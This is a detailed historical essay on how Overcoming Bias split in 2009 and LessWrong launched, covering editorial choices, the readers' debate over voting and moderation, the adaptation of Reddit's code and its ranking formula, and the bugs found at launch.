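# The 2009 Split of Overcoming Bias and the Launch of LessWrong

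## Overcoming Bias before the split, 2006 to 2008

Overcoming Bias was a group blog about the mistakes people make in forming their beliefs. It had several authors, and its editors decided who could publish. The economist Robin Hanson opened it in November 2006, and over the next two years he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the theory of artificial intelligence, wrote most of its posts. Early in 2009 Yudkowsky moved to a new site, LessWrong, a community blog where any reader who met a set condition could publish. Overcoming Bias then became Hanson's personal blog. Most of the choices behind the split concerned how to run a publication.

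Hanson set out the purpose of Overcoming Bias in its first post, on 20 November 2006. He wrote that human minds tend towards overconfidence and wishful thinking, and also tend to believe they have already corrected for these tendencies. He proposed to spend a little less effort on each particular question and a little more on how to be less biased in general. The general effort would cover common patterns of self-deception, statistical methods, computer aids, and social institutions that might discourage bias. The blog could also cover other topics where they illustrated an important bias.

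The blog's contributors disagreed about what a bias was. According to the summaries on LessWrong Wiki's *Overcoming Bias* page, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed within the first week that it was any non-rational factor that systematically pushes beliefs in some domain in one direction. Hanson answered a day later that it was better to think of bias as error that one could avoid with little effort. Yudkowsky distrusted definitions of bias and preferred to point to observed patterns of error, since there are so many ways to be wrong. The subject was so loosely defined that almost anything could qualify, and the topics did drift.

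### The founders and the sponsor

Hanson taught economics at George Mason University and had worked for years on prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. By his account, a 2003 press controversy over one such project, the Policy Analysis Market, tipped the decision to give him tenure in 2005, because his colleagues liked that senators had denounced him. Tenure left him free to start a blog. Around the same time, he became a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University, which sponsored the blog.

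Bostrom ran that institute. According to the *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, he took his doctorate at the London School of Economics in 2000, taught at Yale and came to Oxford in 2003. He founded FHI in 2005 with money from James Martin, a futurist and philanthropist, to study large questions about humanity's prospects. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls only three salaried researchers besides the director in the early years. One of the institute's main interests was how to think well about highly uncertain things, so a blog on bias fitted easily. Sandberg, who worked at FHI, counts the blog as part of its outreach.

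Yudkowsky worked outside academia, at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI that was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The *Timeline of the rationality community*, started by Issa Rice, dates the institute's founding to July 2000. Yudkowsky had been writing since 1996 about the "singularity", a hoped-for or feared leap in intelligence through technology.

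It is hard to say how much FHI's sponsorship involved beyond its name. In his first post, Hanson described the forum as brought to readers by FHI but disclaimed any endorsement by the institute or the university. According to Overcoming Bias' *About* page, none of the supporting organisations paid anyone to blog. Some outsiders still took the blog for an Oxford publication. *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), a blog post published three days after the launch, described it as part of FHI. (Transhumanists favour using technology to take people beyond their biological limits.) In October 2008, a reader who blogged as nameandnature was still recommending it to friends as FHI's blog.

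### How the blog ran

At the start Hanson did not much like the word "blog". Midas Oracle, a site about prediction markets, included his explanation in its launch notice, *Overcoming Bias dot com = Robin Hanson’s group blog on truth discovery*. He used "forum" to mean a place where members mainly talk to each other, though others may listen or join in, while a blog's writers share the work of writing for other people. In *Contributors*, an early note to his fellow authors, he settled on a cross between the two and admitted that it might not work. He asked them to make half their posts accessible to a wide audience, because most readers would leave if they mainly saw formal epistemology, and said that posts should ideally be a screenful of text or less.

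He acted as chief editor. Anyone who wanted to write for the blog had to send him a link to a thoughtful essay on its subject, and he was open about being selective. Someone had to review each post by a person who was not a regular editor before it was published. One such post, Kai Chang's "My Favorite Liar", about a professor who slipped one false statement into each lecture, was the most popular in the blog's history as of late 2008.

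The launch notice on Midas Oracle announced fourteen authors. An early snapshot of the site listed twenty-one, among them Bostrom, the programmer Hal Finney and the economist Justin Wolfers, and over the years the total reached a few dozen. In its first month, though, the blog was mainly Hanson's. The table of early posts on the LessWrong Wiki has 48 entries up to 14 December 2006. Hanson wrote 24 of them, Finney nine and Yudkowsky, the third most frequent author, five. Six other people wrote the remaining ten.

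At the blog's first anniversary, Hanson (2007) reported in *Overcoming Bias After One Year* that it had averaged a bit over two posts a day, or more than 700 in all. He found blogging less of a conversation than he had hoped, even among the co-authors, and was unsure whether others would build on ideas published in blog posts. He cut his own output from six posts a week to three and expected Yudkowsky to keep posting daily, "at least for a while".

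A few weeks later Yudkowsky (2007), in *Misc Meta*, announced that the sidebar would now name only contributors with three or more posts. Although the blog published two posts a day, only eight people had made ten or more in a year: Hanson, Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Finney, Stuart Armstrong, David Balan, Andrew Gelman and James Miller. In November 2008 one commenter described the blog as the "Robin and Eliezer show" with occasional guest hosts.

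Readers who were not authors could take part through the comments, which were moderated and open on most posts. The site received more than twelve thousand comments in its first year and showed those on each post in a single chronological list. Other sites of the period already had threaded comments, which appear beneath the comment they answer, and some kept a karma score, the running total of votes that others cast on a user's writing. Overcoming Bias had neither. One reader complained that a question asked on the second or third page of comments got buried. Signing in was also unreliable. A fault in the login service, TypeKey, stripped the names from people's comments, and Yudkowsky advised them to sign out and type their names by hand.

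The comments mattered to the quality of the blog. nameandnature admired Yudkowsky's clarity but thought that, as a self-taught writer, he needed his clever commenters to tell him when he was covering old ground, had missed a standard objection or was using a term in a non-standard way. Anyone who wanted to contribute something too long for a comment had to e-mail the editors. There were no members' posts for an editor to promote to a more prominent page.

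### A post a day

Yudkowsky rose from third author to mainstay because he decided to change how he worked. *Why I'm Blooking* (Yudkowsky, 2007), written to mark his hundredth post, describes his "writer's molasses". He could write e-mails about as fast as he could type, but a single paper took him four months of full-time work. He suspected that the cause was his habit of rereading and adjusting his text as he wrote, so in August 2007 he resolved to write one post a day for Overcoming Bias. He watched the clock, tried to finish in an hour, or three, and ended up publishing posts he had not perfected, which he thought was good for him. When two talks for a September conference threatened the schedule, he kept to it and gave up sleep and exercise.

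The change is easy to see in the dated archive at GreaterWrong (2006), an alternative interface to LessWrong that includes the posts he later moved there.

| Period | Posts by Yudkowsky |
|---|---|
| 22 November to 23 December 2006 | 7 |
| May 2007 | 6 |
| June 2007 | 3 |
| July 2007 | 5 |
| 1 to 28 August 2007 | 27 |
| 6 to 31 October 2008 | 29 |

These are minimum figures, since any post he never moved would be missing. The last row includes two notices of readers' meetups. In November 2007 his posts totalled 40,965 words, or about 1,365 a day. Several posts in the GreaterWrong list for autumn 2008 have reading times of ten minutes or more, much longer than Hanson's screenful.

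Yudkowsky (2008) writes on his website that he blogged daily at Overcoming Bias from August 2007 through May 2009. His first post there, "The Martial Art of Rationality", dates from 22 November 2006, but he posted only occasionally for nine months before starting to post daily. The period he gives must also include his last months of daily posts on LessWrong, which opened in a test version on 26 February 2009, because Hanson says Yudkowsky moved there early that year. Yudkowsky took his old posts with him so that the new site would not open empty, and LessWrong's archive therefore includes posts that are older than the site.

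### The Sequences

Yudkowsky's posts increasingly built on one another. In late August 2007, for example, he published "Fake Explanations", "Guessing the Teacher's Password", "Fake Causality", "Semantic Stopsigns" and "Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions" within six days, all about explanations that explain nothing. Later posts linked to earlier ones for every idea they relied on. Such runs became known as the Sequences, which the EA Forum describes as thematic collections of posts to read in a specific order. Yudkowsky called the material "heavily interdependent", recommended reading it in chronological order, and put a graph of the dependencies on his website.

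The method let him argue at book length in daily instalments, and some readers loved it. One wrote in November 2008 of enjoying the "rabbit trail" of links back in time, and another had spent two weeks of free time reading the archive straight through. Several others admitted that he was publishing faster than they could read, and because new posts relied so much on earlier ones, readers who fell behind had trouble following them. The blog also showed the newest post first, although the writing was meant to be read from the oldest, and one reader asked for a table of contents.

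The audience grew regardless. In *Whither OB?*, Yudkowsky (2008) put the traffic at over a quarter-million pageviews a month, a figure that recurs in accounts of the blog. On his website he wrote "around" a quarter-million. He gave no breakdown, but the number is plausible. Hanson had counted half a million visits in the first year, to November 2007, and Yudkowsky announced the millionth before the middle of April 2008. If both men used the same counter, the second half-million took less than five months, or at least 100,000 visits a month. Two or three pages per visit would bring the total to Yudkowsky's figure. The number of readers was much smaller, since the figure counts pages opened.

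### The book

Yudkowsky meant the posts to be raw material for a book. He called this "blooking", from "blook", a word then in use for a book made out of blog posts. From September 2007 he told readers that he was producing text to edit later and collecting feedback along the way, but he made no promises about the result.

By early 2008 Yudkowsky had a detailed plan, which he laid out in *Penguicon & Blook* (Yudkowsky, 2008). He would first finish the long sequences on rationality, which he thought would take at least another two months. Then he might spend a month or two on large sequences about transhumanism, if readers wanted them. His self-imposed deadline for finishing the sequences was August 2008. After that he would write shorter, independent posts, perhaps four a week, and use the free days to compile the old ones into e-books of about 20,000 words each. The e-books would go into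 a 500-page printed compendium. He would wait until the full argument was available somewhere before picking the easiest and best-liked topics for a short popular book and looking for an agent who believed it could be a bestseller.

One reader, whose wife was a published author, warned that publishers might balk at material that had already appeared online. Yudkowsky replied that he planned a nearly complete rewrite that would keep less than half of the sentences. Another reader, Tom McCabe, doubted that the book would find anyone useful whom the blog had not already reached. Yudkowsky's answer shows that his purpose went far beyond a general interest in bias. He hoped that seven years after publication he could hire researchers who had read the popular book as graduate students, gone on to the long one, and then practised until they were ready to work on "FAI" (friendly AI), meaning advanced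 AI that is safe and beneficial to people. He hoped that hedge fund traders who had come up the same way would fund the work. Most of the people joining the Singularity Institute at the time, he wrote, had read things he had written ten years earlier and now considered garbage.

In 2008 the plan stalled at its first stage. The sequences were still running after August, and through October Yudkowsky was publishing about a post a day, with no sign of the four-day week or the e-books. In mid-November he told readers that he was not finished but was "way over schedule" and needed to move on soon. An edited collection came out years later. *Rationality from AI to Zombies was released today*, the announcement on the EA Forum, credits Robbie Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with getting it done.

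## What to do when both main authors cut back: the options of November 2008

On 17 November 2008, three days before the blog's second anniversary, Yudkowsky asked readers what should become of it. His post "Whither OB?" began by describing a shortage of writers. Hanson planned to start posting less soon. Yudkowsky was behind on his own plans and meant to stop posting daily, though he doubted he could stop altogether.

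When Hanson halved his output at the blog's first anniversary, he admitted in *Overcoming Bias After One Year* that he had been wondering for a while whether he should blog at all. A few weeks before the second anniversary, he told readers in *Last Post Requests?* that he was strongly tempted to quit for a time and work on "more ambitious projects". He asked them to suggest final topics so that he could leave with some sense of completion. One reader recommended two posts a week, scheduled in advance so that the blog would seem continuous. Another asked why blogging got in the way of ambitious projects, and whether it was just a matter of time. By mid-November, according to Yudkowsky, Hanson intended only to cut back, and not until the two of them had held a long-awaited debate about self-improving AI.

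In early December, a blogger for the economics site Econlib (2008) mentioned the plan to cut back while arguing that scholars should blog more and put less effort into journal articles. The blogger concluded that Hanson must see the trade-off differently. One commenter pointed out that Hanson might think more blogging would be good for science but journal articles would be far better for his own career. Another said he would believe in the cutback when he saw it, since people who announce such things keep coming back.

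In "Brief Break", a notice preserved in Overcoming Bias' *Monthly Archives* (2008) for August, Yudkowsky told readers that he felt burned out. He said his posts took too long to write, which left him less time to recover and made the next ones harder. He planned to take at most a week off, his first holiday in more than a year, and promised to post a few quotations a day in the meantime. He hoped that his posts would become shorter and easier once he had dealt with a few remaining hard subjects in AI.

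Yudkowsky had not slowed down by November. GreaterWrong lists 33 posts by him for that month, two of them meetup notices, and gives five of them reading times of ten minutes or more. On the day of "Whither OB?" he had already published a nine-minute essay on logic and neural networks. He was also three months past the August deadline in *Penguicon & Blook*, so he had good reason to want to slow down, but he did not do so for another six months. "Whither OB?" described a shortage he expected, so the blog had some time to prepare for it.

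### Three options

The first option was to find enough good authors to keep up a post a day. Yudkowsky imagined seven people who could and would each write one post a week, and he ruled out any compromise on quality. This option had the advantage of keeping the blog's format and editors. But enough authors would be hard to find, because a weekly author writes about fifty posts a year, and only eight people had written even ten in the blog's first year. Even if both founders took a weekly slot, the plan would need five more authors.

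Only one reader in the thread, Z. M. Davis, came close to volunteering. He found the idea of seven weekly bloggers intriguing and wondered whether he had enough ideas to be one of them, but in a second comment he decided not to commit to anything. Two others suggested ways to fill the gap with less work. One proposed that the editors slowly search the web for suitable writing, ask permission to re-post it, and invite the author to write more. The other thought an editor could summarise a surprising experiment from the research on bias once or twice a week, with a link to the paper and room for comments. This commenter argued that not every post had to be original and that there were plenty of experiments the blog had not covered.

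Yudkowsky's second option was a more community-based format. He and Hanson would not have time to vet every essay if many more people began to write, so he suggested a forum where anyone could post and readers would vote posts up or down. The editors would promote the posts they thought worthy to a front page. They would look mainly at posts that readers had voted up, and so spend almost no time on poor ones.

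An open forum could lower the quality of the posts, which several readers named as the one thing the blog had to protect. Under the old arrangement, the editors kept bad posts from appearing. In an open forum, readers would have to see bad posts to vote them down, and the voters might not share the editors' standards.

The third option was to close the blog to new submissions and keep its archive online permanently. Yudkowsky said the blog had had a good run. He credited "Nick", evidently Bostrom, with the main argument for closing, which was that the blog should not keep going if that meant slow degeneration. Closing would cost almost nothing and protect what was already there. It also suited the material because, as one reader remarked, posts that were not about politics or the latest gadgets kept their value for a very long time. One commenter came close to endorsing the idea, wanting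 quality maintained above all and, failing that, preferring to see the site frozen at its height rather than tarnished.

Yudkowsky countered by pointing to the size of the audience. He and Hanson had built something that seemed like it should be important, and giving it up felt premature to him. Bostrom's argument also didn't apply if the blog could publish less without lowering its standard.

Yudkowsky listed three possible directions: a daily blog with more authors, a community site, and an archive. He did not list a slower blog separately, although the plan he went on to recommend included one. One reader asked why daily posting was a "shibboleth", since he would still read the site if Yudkowsky posted once a week.

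### The evidence of "My Favorite Liar"

Yudkowsky had one piece of evidence that readers could supply good posts. Kai Chang's guest post was the blog's most popular and was still drawing visits. Yudkowsky reasoned that if a tenth of the readers each contributed one story as good, the blog would have plenty to publish. Even with only a thousand regular readers, that would be a hundred posts, enough for more than three months at one a day.

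*My Favorite Liar* describes a professor, "Dr. K", who taught a ten-week course on corporate finance and challenged his students to catch the lie in each lecture. The early lies were obvious, and many students raised their hands. Later ones were subtle, and when nobody caught one, the students went home to search their notes. After the hardest lecture of the term, they came back with theory after theory, and he rejected them all. That lecture contained no lie, so the lie was his statement on the first day that every lecture would have one.

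The history of Chang's story weakens the inference that Yudkowsky drew from its appearance on Overcoming Bias. *Lying, deceit and effective teaching*, from UAF CTL, a university teaching centre in Alaska, cites the post as a 2008 publication. But Chang had put the story online by December 2006, when Casnocha (2006), in *My Lecture Will Contain One Lie*, was glad that he had "finally blogged" it after telling it for the third time. Casnocha quotes the professor's opening speech in the same words that Overcoming Bias later used. Chang had thus refined the story in conversation and published it elsewhere more than a year before it ran on Overcoming Bias. The blog gave him a much larger audience, but it had not prompted him to write. His case supports the proposal to search the web for suitable writing at least as well as it supports an open forum.

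Much of that audience came from outside. A commenter on "Whither OB?" had submitted the story to Reddit, where users vote links up and down, and it collected 1,050 votes, a lot for the site at the time. Berkun wrote in *Why Teachers Should Lie (to promote critical thinking)* that he found the story through the link-sharing blog kottke.org and thought the professor might have taken the idea from a 1995 essay by the critic Neil Postman. A self-contained story about a clever teacher spreads easily because readers need no background. Most of Yudkowsky's posts that month were parts of long arguments that newcomers would have struggled to follow. The many visits to Chang's post therefore show what the wider internet liked, but they are weak evidence of what regular readers wanted and no evidence that the visitors came back.

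Chang's story was also the single best case. One post in an archive of many hundreds has to be the most popular, perhaps by a long way, but the success of a community site would depend on posts by ordinary readers. An editor had approved Chang's story, whereas the forum would let anyone publish unchecked. Yudkowsky could have compared guest posts as a group with the regulars' posts, or counted how many submissions the editors turned away, but he gave neither figure.

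The example shows only that someone with no wish to become a regular blogger might still have one excellent post to offer, and that the existing rules made it a nuisance to submit. Davis was a possible case. He had ideas for a couple of posts that he had never written up, and he kept no blog of his own because it would take too much time, but he also disliked the community format. Reddit's voters had recognised a good post, which counts a little in favour of voting.

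### The hybrid

Yudkowsky preferred to combine parts of the first two options and avoid the third. Overcoming Bias would stay open and invite new authors, but publish fewer posts "of the same gravitas". He would also start a community site with user submissions and shorter, more frequent posts. He had plenty of light material, such as links, to post there. If the community site failed, the old blog would remain.

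He had started out trying to fill a daily slot, but ended up wanting to launch an "online rationalist community" for people who try to reason well. He wanted readers to be able to find and meet others who lived nearby, vote on posts, links and comments, follow threaded discussions, and see only the new comments on posts they had marked. He assumed they were busy, and he had no interest in the kind of social site that let users "throw sheep at one another".

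The Future of Humanity Institute and the Singularity Institute had both volunteered to provide funding if necessary. Yudkowsky did not say how much, but he mentioned the offer to make clear that the choice of program need not be limited to free software. Most of the practical questions in his post were about which program to use, and readers suggested many. Money could pay for a program and for someone to adapt it, but it was less clear that it would solve the shortage of people who could write a good post every week or who had time to choose among other people's posts.

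### The readers' replies

GreaterWrong shows 53 comments on the post. Several people commented more than once and many comments made more than one point, so any tally of opinions is rough. The respondents were also people who liked the existing blog enough to discuss its future. People whom a different kind of site might have attracted were mostly not there to vote for it.

The most common reply was that fewer posts would be fine. Readers made this point in about seventeen comments, and none asked for the daily pace to continue. Several already had a backlog of unread posts, and one would stay subscribed even at a post a month. The problem that "Whither OB?" opened with hardly existed for these readers, so the case for a new site had to rest on something other than a need for more posts.

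A reader called Roland gave another reason for a forum. He wrote that Overcoming Bias was great but had only the "top guns", and that people of lower rank had nowhere to ask a question or publish an idea. He thought somebody who did not understand what a prior was (in probability theory, the degree of belief one starts from before seeing new evidence) should be able to start a discussion and get an answer from someone qualified, which would also save Yudkowsky's time. He wanted two levels, so that people with little time could read only the best posts on the blog and ignore the forum. When Davis pointed out that an unofficial forum already existed, Roland answered that there had to be one central place. Others agreed that few readers would gather at a forum the blog did not officially back. In about a dozen comments, readers favoured a forum or members' section, although not all of them wanted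 voting.

Several people favored human moderators. One said he had never seen an automated system that really worked. At best, he said, such systems removed the worst spam and abuse, and they were still prone to mob rule. He recommended following MetaFilter, a community site with three and a half moderators, some automatic reporting of good and bad contributions, and a public area for arguing about the site itself. He added that good writers are not necessarily good moderators, which counted against a plan that relied on the blog's main writers to pick the best posts. Another reader wanted a "benign dictator" to choose posts from an invitation-only forum, with a lower forum where people could earn an invitation, and possibly a long series of such forums.

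A commenter called Bo objected to that proposal. He could not imagine a tiered system that would not degenerate into a contest for status, and asked for an example of one that had not. One suggested remedy was to treat the blog and the community site as having different purposes, so that neither ranked above the other. Another was anonymity, which one person raised as a joke about an anonymous message board and then began to favor. He argued that usernames were a bad compromise because people with too much time became heavily invested in their online characters. He thought a site should either do without names or ask for real ones along with a small fee to deter time-wasters.

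Cameron, another commenter, proposed hiding names but showing each writer's karma, so that readers could benefit from one another's judgement without favouring their friends. Nick Tarleton objected that karma shows whom the community trusts but does not let a reader decide for himself whom to follow. Cameron conceded that this drawback was unavoidable.

### Predictions

Some of the objections were matters of taste. Others were forecasts, and a few were definite enough for later events to settle.

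The plainest disagreement was about who would write. One commenter doubted that users' posts would ever become central to the site, and expected at most a sidebar from which a post might occasionally be promoted to the front page. Another, who read the blog mainly for Yudkowsky, doubted that other writers like him had been waiting for Overcoming Bias to become a "mob-rule forum". Roland expected the opposite and warned against underestimating what the "no-names" could contribute. These predictions could be tested by checking who had written the site's most prominent posts a few years later.

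In another forecast, one reader argued that a site run on its members' posts works well with a small group of involved people, but that with any real growth it declines as Digg did, a large site where users voted on news links. This implies that posts and comments should get worse as membership rises, which is harder to test because people disagree about quality. The same reader thought that much better methods than ordinary voting were possible and that hardly anyone had explored them.

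About seven commenters distrusted voting, mostly because they expected it to produce conformity. One predicted groupthink, fifty discussions of the same issue, and posts asking for an upvote from anyone who disliked President Bush. A reader called Abigail gave a sharper example, writing as a believer who thought the way to overcome bias was to read the Bible and whose friends would all vote for his posts. Cameron replied that every system has a worst case. A site could avoid the organised voting in Abigail's scenario and still suffer from groupthink, which only requires members to reward what they already believe. The test for groupthink would be how members voted on well-argued posts that contradicted the majority's opinions.

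One critic of voting had a counterexample to his own case in Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers, where discussions had stayed good. He credited simple rules, such as politeness, and the closeness between members and moderators. He concluded that members should vote on the rules and leave moderators to enforce them. If he was right, a site that relied on votes alone would deteriorate or end up appointing moderators.

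Bo's warning is less useful as a prediction, because almost any site with visible scores will have some competition for status, and he did not say how much would count as degeneration. One reader liked the idea of a community but expected it to attract people who thought of themselves as rational without sincerely trying to improve. He may have been right, but his prediction is also less useful because nobody can count insincere members. He suggested a hierarchy based on real achievement in reasoning instead, which is close to what Bo feared.

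Yudkowsky went ahead with a community site. The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the registration of lesswrong.com to 10 December 2008, a little over three weeks after he had asked for advice.

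## Choosing and adapting the software

The software had to provide the features on Yudkowsky's November 2008 wish list: voting, threads, a quick way to find new comments, and help with meeting other readers. He understood that a program called Scoop could handle members' posts, votes and a front page, and asked whether anyone knew of something better.

Readers named a dozen or so sites and programs. These were the main candidates:

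| System | What it offered | Could others reuse the code? |
|---|---|---|
| Scoop | Members' own "diaries", voting, a front page | Yes |
| Slash | Threaded comments that readers helped to moderate | Yes |
| Reddit | Voting on links and comments, threaded comments, karma | Yes |
| Hacker News | Much the same, with some powers reserved for members with enough karma | Yes |
| Stack Overflow | Questions, with answers ranked by vote | No |
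| Vanilla | An ordinary forum with good tools for moderators | Yes |
| Kareha | A bare message board for anonymous posting | Yes |

Scoop ran the discussion site Kuro5hin and the large political site Daily Kos. The reader who brought up Daily Kos liked its diaries as a way of involving people, though he expected them to be worse than the posts on Overcoming Bias. He also reported that Daily Kos was writing its own replacement for Scoop, which counted against the program. The only discussion of Slash, the program behind the technology site Slashdot, was a one-sentence comment that it fitted the criteria.

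Readers knew these systems as users, so they mostly judged the discussions, which depend on the people at least as much as on the software. Hacker News had the best reputation. When Yudkowsky later cited it as a site that was doing fine, a regular critic replied that it had just stayed too unpopular to deteriorate. Nobody could separate the effect of its software from the effects of its size and moderators.

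Other suggestions would have produced a different kind of site. One reader wanted something like a wiki, where people would build a shared map of the subject. Another proposed a searchable newsgroup. A third regretted that hardly anyone had followed up Raph Levien's work on "attack-resistant trust metrics", which give a person's ratings more weight when trusted people vouch for them, so that creating many fake accounts adds little influence. Nobody named a program that would help readers find others nearby.

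One reader suggested that customising Reddit's software might be a good place to start, because its source code was now open and, he wrote, it had the best commenting system on the web. Yudkowsky had already asked for "something Reddit-like" for the voting. Early in 2009 he announced that the new site would run on Reddit's code, but he did not say why he had preferred it to the other options.

### Reddit's code and its ranking formula

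Reddit released the code on 18 June 2008, five months before Yudkowsky's question. BetaNews' *Reddit opens everything plus the kitchen sink to the OSS community* puts the company's team at five people. Reddit held back only the parts that protected the site against cheating and spam, presumably because publishing them would have helped cheaters. Reddit explained on its page about the release that "open source" meant anyone could download the code and submit improvements.

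Reddit released its code under the Common Public Attribution License. Hedengren's *Reddit Goes Open Source* quotes the company's explanation that this was basically the Mozilla licence with a handful of changes. Anyone who ran the code on a public site had to publish their modifications and make clear that the site was running Reddit code. LessWrong could therefore use the program for free, but would have to publish its own version.

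Reddit's programmers had first written the site in Lisp, but the version they released was the second, written in Python. *Reddit.com Goes Open Source* (2008), a programmer's blog post from the day of the release, lists the main components: Pylons, a framework for building websites; Mako, which generates the pages; and a home-made database layer built on the SQLAlchemy library. Reddit's own FAQ still named a different framework.

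The code contained a formula for deciding which items were "hot". Let *s* be an item's upvotes minus its downvotes, and *t* the number of seconds from 7:46:43 a.m. on 8 December 2005 to the moment of posting. For an item with more upvotes than downvotes, the formula as given by Miller, in *Deriving the Reddit Formula*, comes to

hot score = log₁₀(*s*) + *t* / 45,000

The logarithm means that each tenfold increase in net votes adds one point. So does being posted 45,000 seconds later, which is twelve and a half hours. Suppose that one post goes up at eight on Monday morning and another at half past eight that evening. Counting time from the first post gives these scores:

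| Post | Net votes | Points for votes | Points for time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 40 | 1.60 | 0 | 1.60 |
| Evening | 5 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.70 |

The evening post ranks higher with an eighth of the votes, and the morning post needs more than 50 votes to overtake it. Doubling a post's votes raises its rank as much as posting it about three and three-quarter hours later, whether the votes go from 5 to 10 or from 500 to 1,000, so a post's first votes affect its rank far more than later ones.

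Miller's version includes a later correction to how the formula treated unpopular items. Before the correction, the code subtracted the time term from any item with more downvotes than upvotes, and left the term out if the two were equal. For an item posted on 26 February 2009, the day LessWrong opened, the time term was about 2,258 points, while a thousand net votes were worth only three. A new item whose score fell from one to zero would therefore have dropped from the top of the list to below every item with a positive score, including those from years before.

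An item's hot score changes only when someone votes on it, because its posting time is fixed. Older items sink because newer ones start higher. Hacker News, by contrast, normally recalculated a story's rank when it received a vote, and also recalculated one random story from the top 50 every thirty seconds, according to *Inside the news.yc ranking formula* (2009). Without that second step, a story that had stopped attracting votes could have stayed where it was.

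A ranking formula that works on a scale of half a day suits news links better than long essays, especially essays that Yudkowsky wanted people to keep reading in order for years. LessWrong reduced the problem by letting editors choose front-page posts, but the formula still mattered wherever the site sorted by popularity.

LessWrong very probably kept Reddit's ranking formula. LessWrong's description of its old repository confirms that the code was a fork of Reddit's, but doesn't discuss the ranking. In 2011 the site's developers wrote that they had mostly changed its appearance and added features. A reader also noted, in a comment on *New “Best” comment sorting system*, that choosing "popular" in the menu put the word "hot" in the browser's address bar. This evidence doesn't rule out a small change to the numbers in the formula.

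### Turning a link site into a blog

Tricycle Developments, an Australian software company soon renamed Trike Apps, did the work. The site's developer started on it in January 2009, when he joined the company, and described the project in *My First New Site is Live* (2009) as turning the Reddit source into "a kind of community blogging platform with voting and karma". It was his first project in Python and the first site he had worked on from start to finish for someone else. He was evidently the "Wes" who later answered questions about the code for Trike. Matthew Fallshaw and David Powell also appear as members of Trike in *Hacking on LW*, a mailing-list discussion from January 2012, where Fallshaw says Powell had recently done the most work on the site.

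It is unclear whether either of the institutes that had offered funding paid for the first version. Trike continued to host and maintain the site for years. LessWrong Wiki's *Administration* page, which dates from late in the old site's life, lists the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as the source of financial support, but this does not establish who paid in 2009.

Reddit's members mainly submitted links to other websites, but LessWrong needed to publish whole essays. Trike therefore added a new type of item, the article, and an editor that displayed text much as it would appear on the page. Authors could write without knowing HTML, the code that formats web pages.

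Commenters had to register. Reddit's code did not support anonymous comments, and Yudkowsky warned that these might disappear for a while, although he thought they mattered for attracting new people. Readers would have to prove that they were human only once, when they registered, instead of with every comment. Overcoming Bias's limit of 50 comments per page would also no longer apply. One reader suggested a shared account called "anonymous" with a public password. Another had seen this tried on Reddit for a thread of confessions. People posted some good stories, but a few hours later a vandal logged in and deleted them. The second reader thought a shared account would work only if nobody could use it to delete or edit other people's comments.

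Some people liked the design at once. One reader called it awesome compared with either Reddit or Overcoming Bias, and said not a pixel was out of place. Others complained about the justified text, which is harder to read on a screen, and about a header image of almost 400 kilobytes. Trike had replaced Reddit's voting arrows with the words "Vote up" and "Vote down". One newcomer mistook the minus sign beside the score for a button and wondered for the first few seconds why he could only vote down.

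### The first bug reports

The site opened on 26 February 2009 with a thread called "Issues, Bugs, and Requested Features". The developer wrote that readers had flooded it with all three. He thought the launch was going well, apart from a user with a questionable name who posted off-topic material.

Drafts caused some of the worst confusion. When an author saved an unfinished article, it appeared to him in the site's lists of new posts, looking just like a published one. One man left an article as a draft for three hours, thinking he had published it. Another wondered why his article had drawn no response, looked for a "Publish" button, and found that he had to click "Edit" instead. The site search sent people to Trike's test server. A reader who could not log in found that password recovery was also broken, and had to open a second account to report the problem because only members could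 do so.

The karma system also had a bug. One member suggested renaming the score and received only downvotes for it. A few days later, his karma appeared as 4,294,967,293, or 2³² − 3, when it was really −3. A computer that stores whole numbers in 32 binary digits has 2³² possible patterns. When negative numbers are allowed, programs conventionally use the pattern for 2³² − 3 to represent −3. Some part of the code had read that pattern as an ordinary positive number.

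Another member's karma appeared as 2³² + 437, which this explanation alone can't account for because it is too large for a 32-bit number. The error probably came from how the site calculated the total. According to notes on the code in *Prize for the best introduction to the LessWrong*, the database didn't store total karma. The program added a member's karma from articles to their karma from comments whenever the total was requested. If the code already did this in 2009, a member with −10 from articles and 447 from comments should have had 437. Misreading only the −10 would turn it into 2³² − 10, and adding 447 gives 2³² + 437. Any other pair of scores that added up to 437 would give the same result if one of them was negative.

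Another fault let users keep the karma from comments they had deleted. Because every comment at first earned its author one point, anyone could post rubbish, delete it a second later and repeat until they had enough karma to publish. Yudkowsky suspected one departed member of doing this, but the man replied that he had simply deleted his account after Yudkowsky told him he was not ready to comment. Trike had already changed the scoring by then.

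Some of the old posts from Overcoming Bias were damaged in the move. Stray Japanese characters appeared in "Brain Breakthrough! It's Made of Neurons". "The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy" had lost its author's name and was labeled "deleted". "Interpersonal Entanglement" had lost the spaces around italic words, and some other posts had lost comments or a picture. The list in "37 Ways That Words Can Be Wrong" had split in two, with one part numbered from 1 to 5 and the other from 1 to 32. A reader reported the numbering error again in a later thread, so the first round of repairs had not fixed it.

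The "popular" sort puzzled people for longer. In his spring progress report, *Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky wrote that with threaded, rated and sorted comments, the first comment a reader saw would be highly intelligent. A reader named Hal checked this on a well-known post. When he sorted by "popular", the first comment was a few hours old and had one point and no replies. Another reader told him to use "top" instead, admitting that he couldn't work out what "popular" did. Reddit's formula would explain Hal's result, because it ranks a new one-point comment level with a ten-point comment posted twelve and a half hours earlier. Hal also found that a small sidebar setting had restricted his lists to the current day, which had skewed his view of the whole site.

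The site launched with the voting and threaded comments requested in the November wish list, but it was less successful at helping readers follow new comments. One reader found conversations even harder to follow than on Overcoming Bias, because a new reply could appear anywhere in the tree. Several readers asked for a plain list of comments by date, or for the site to highlight those posted since their last visit. Trike later added a meetups section to help people meet offline, another request on the list.

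### Volunteers and the cost of a fork

In the progress report, Yudkowsky asked for Python programmers who could spare a day or two to work on features he already had in mind. A member named Marcello had written a Firefox extension that hid authors' names and vote counts so that readers could judge comments for themselves, and Yudkowsky wanted it built into the site. He also wanted to try separate buttons for agreement and quality, since readers complained that people voted up whatever they agreed with.

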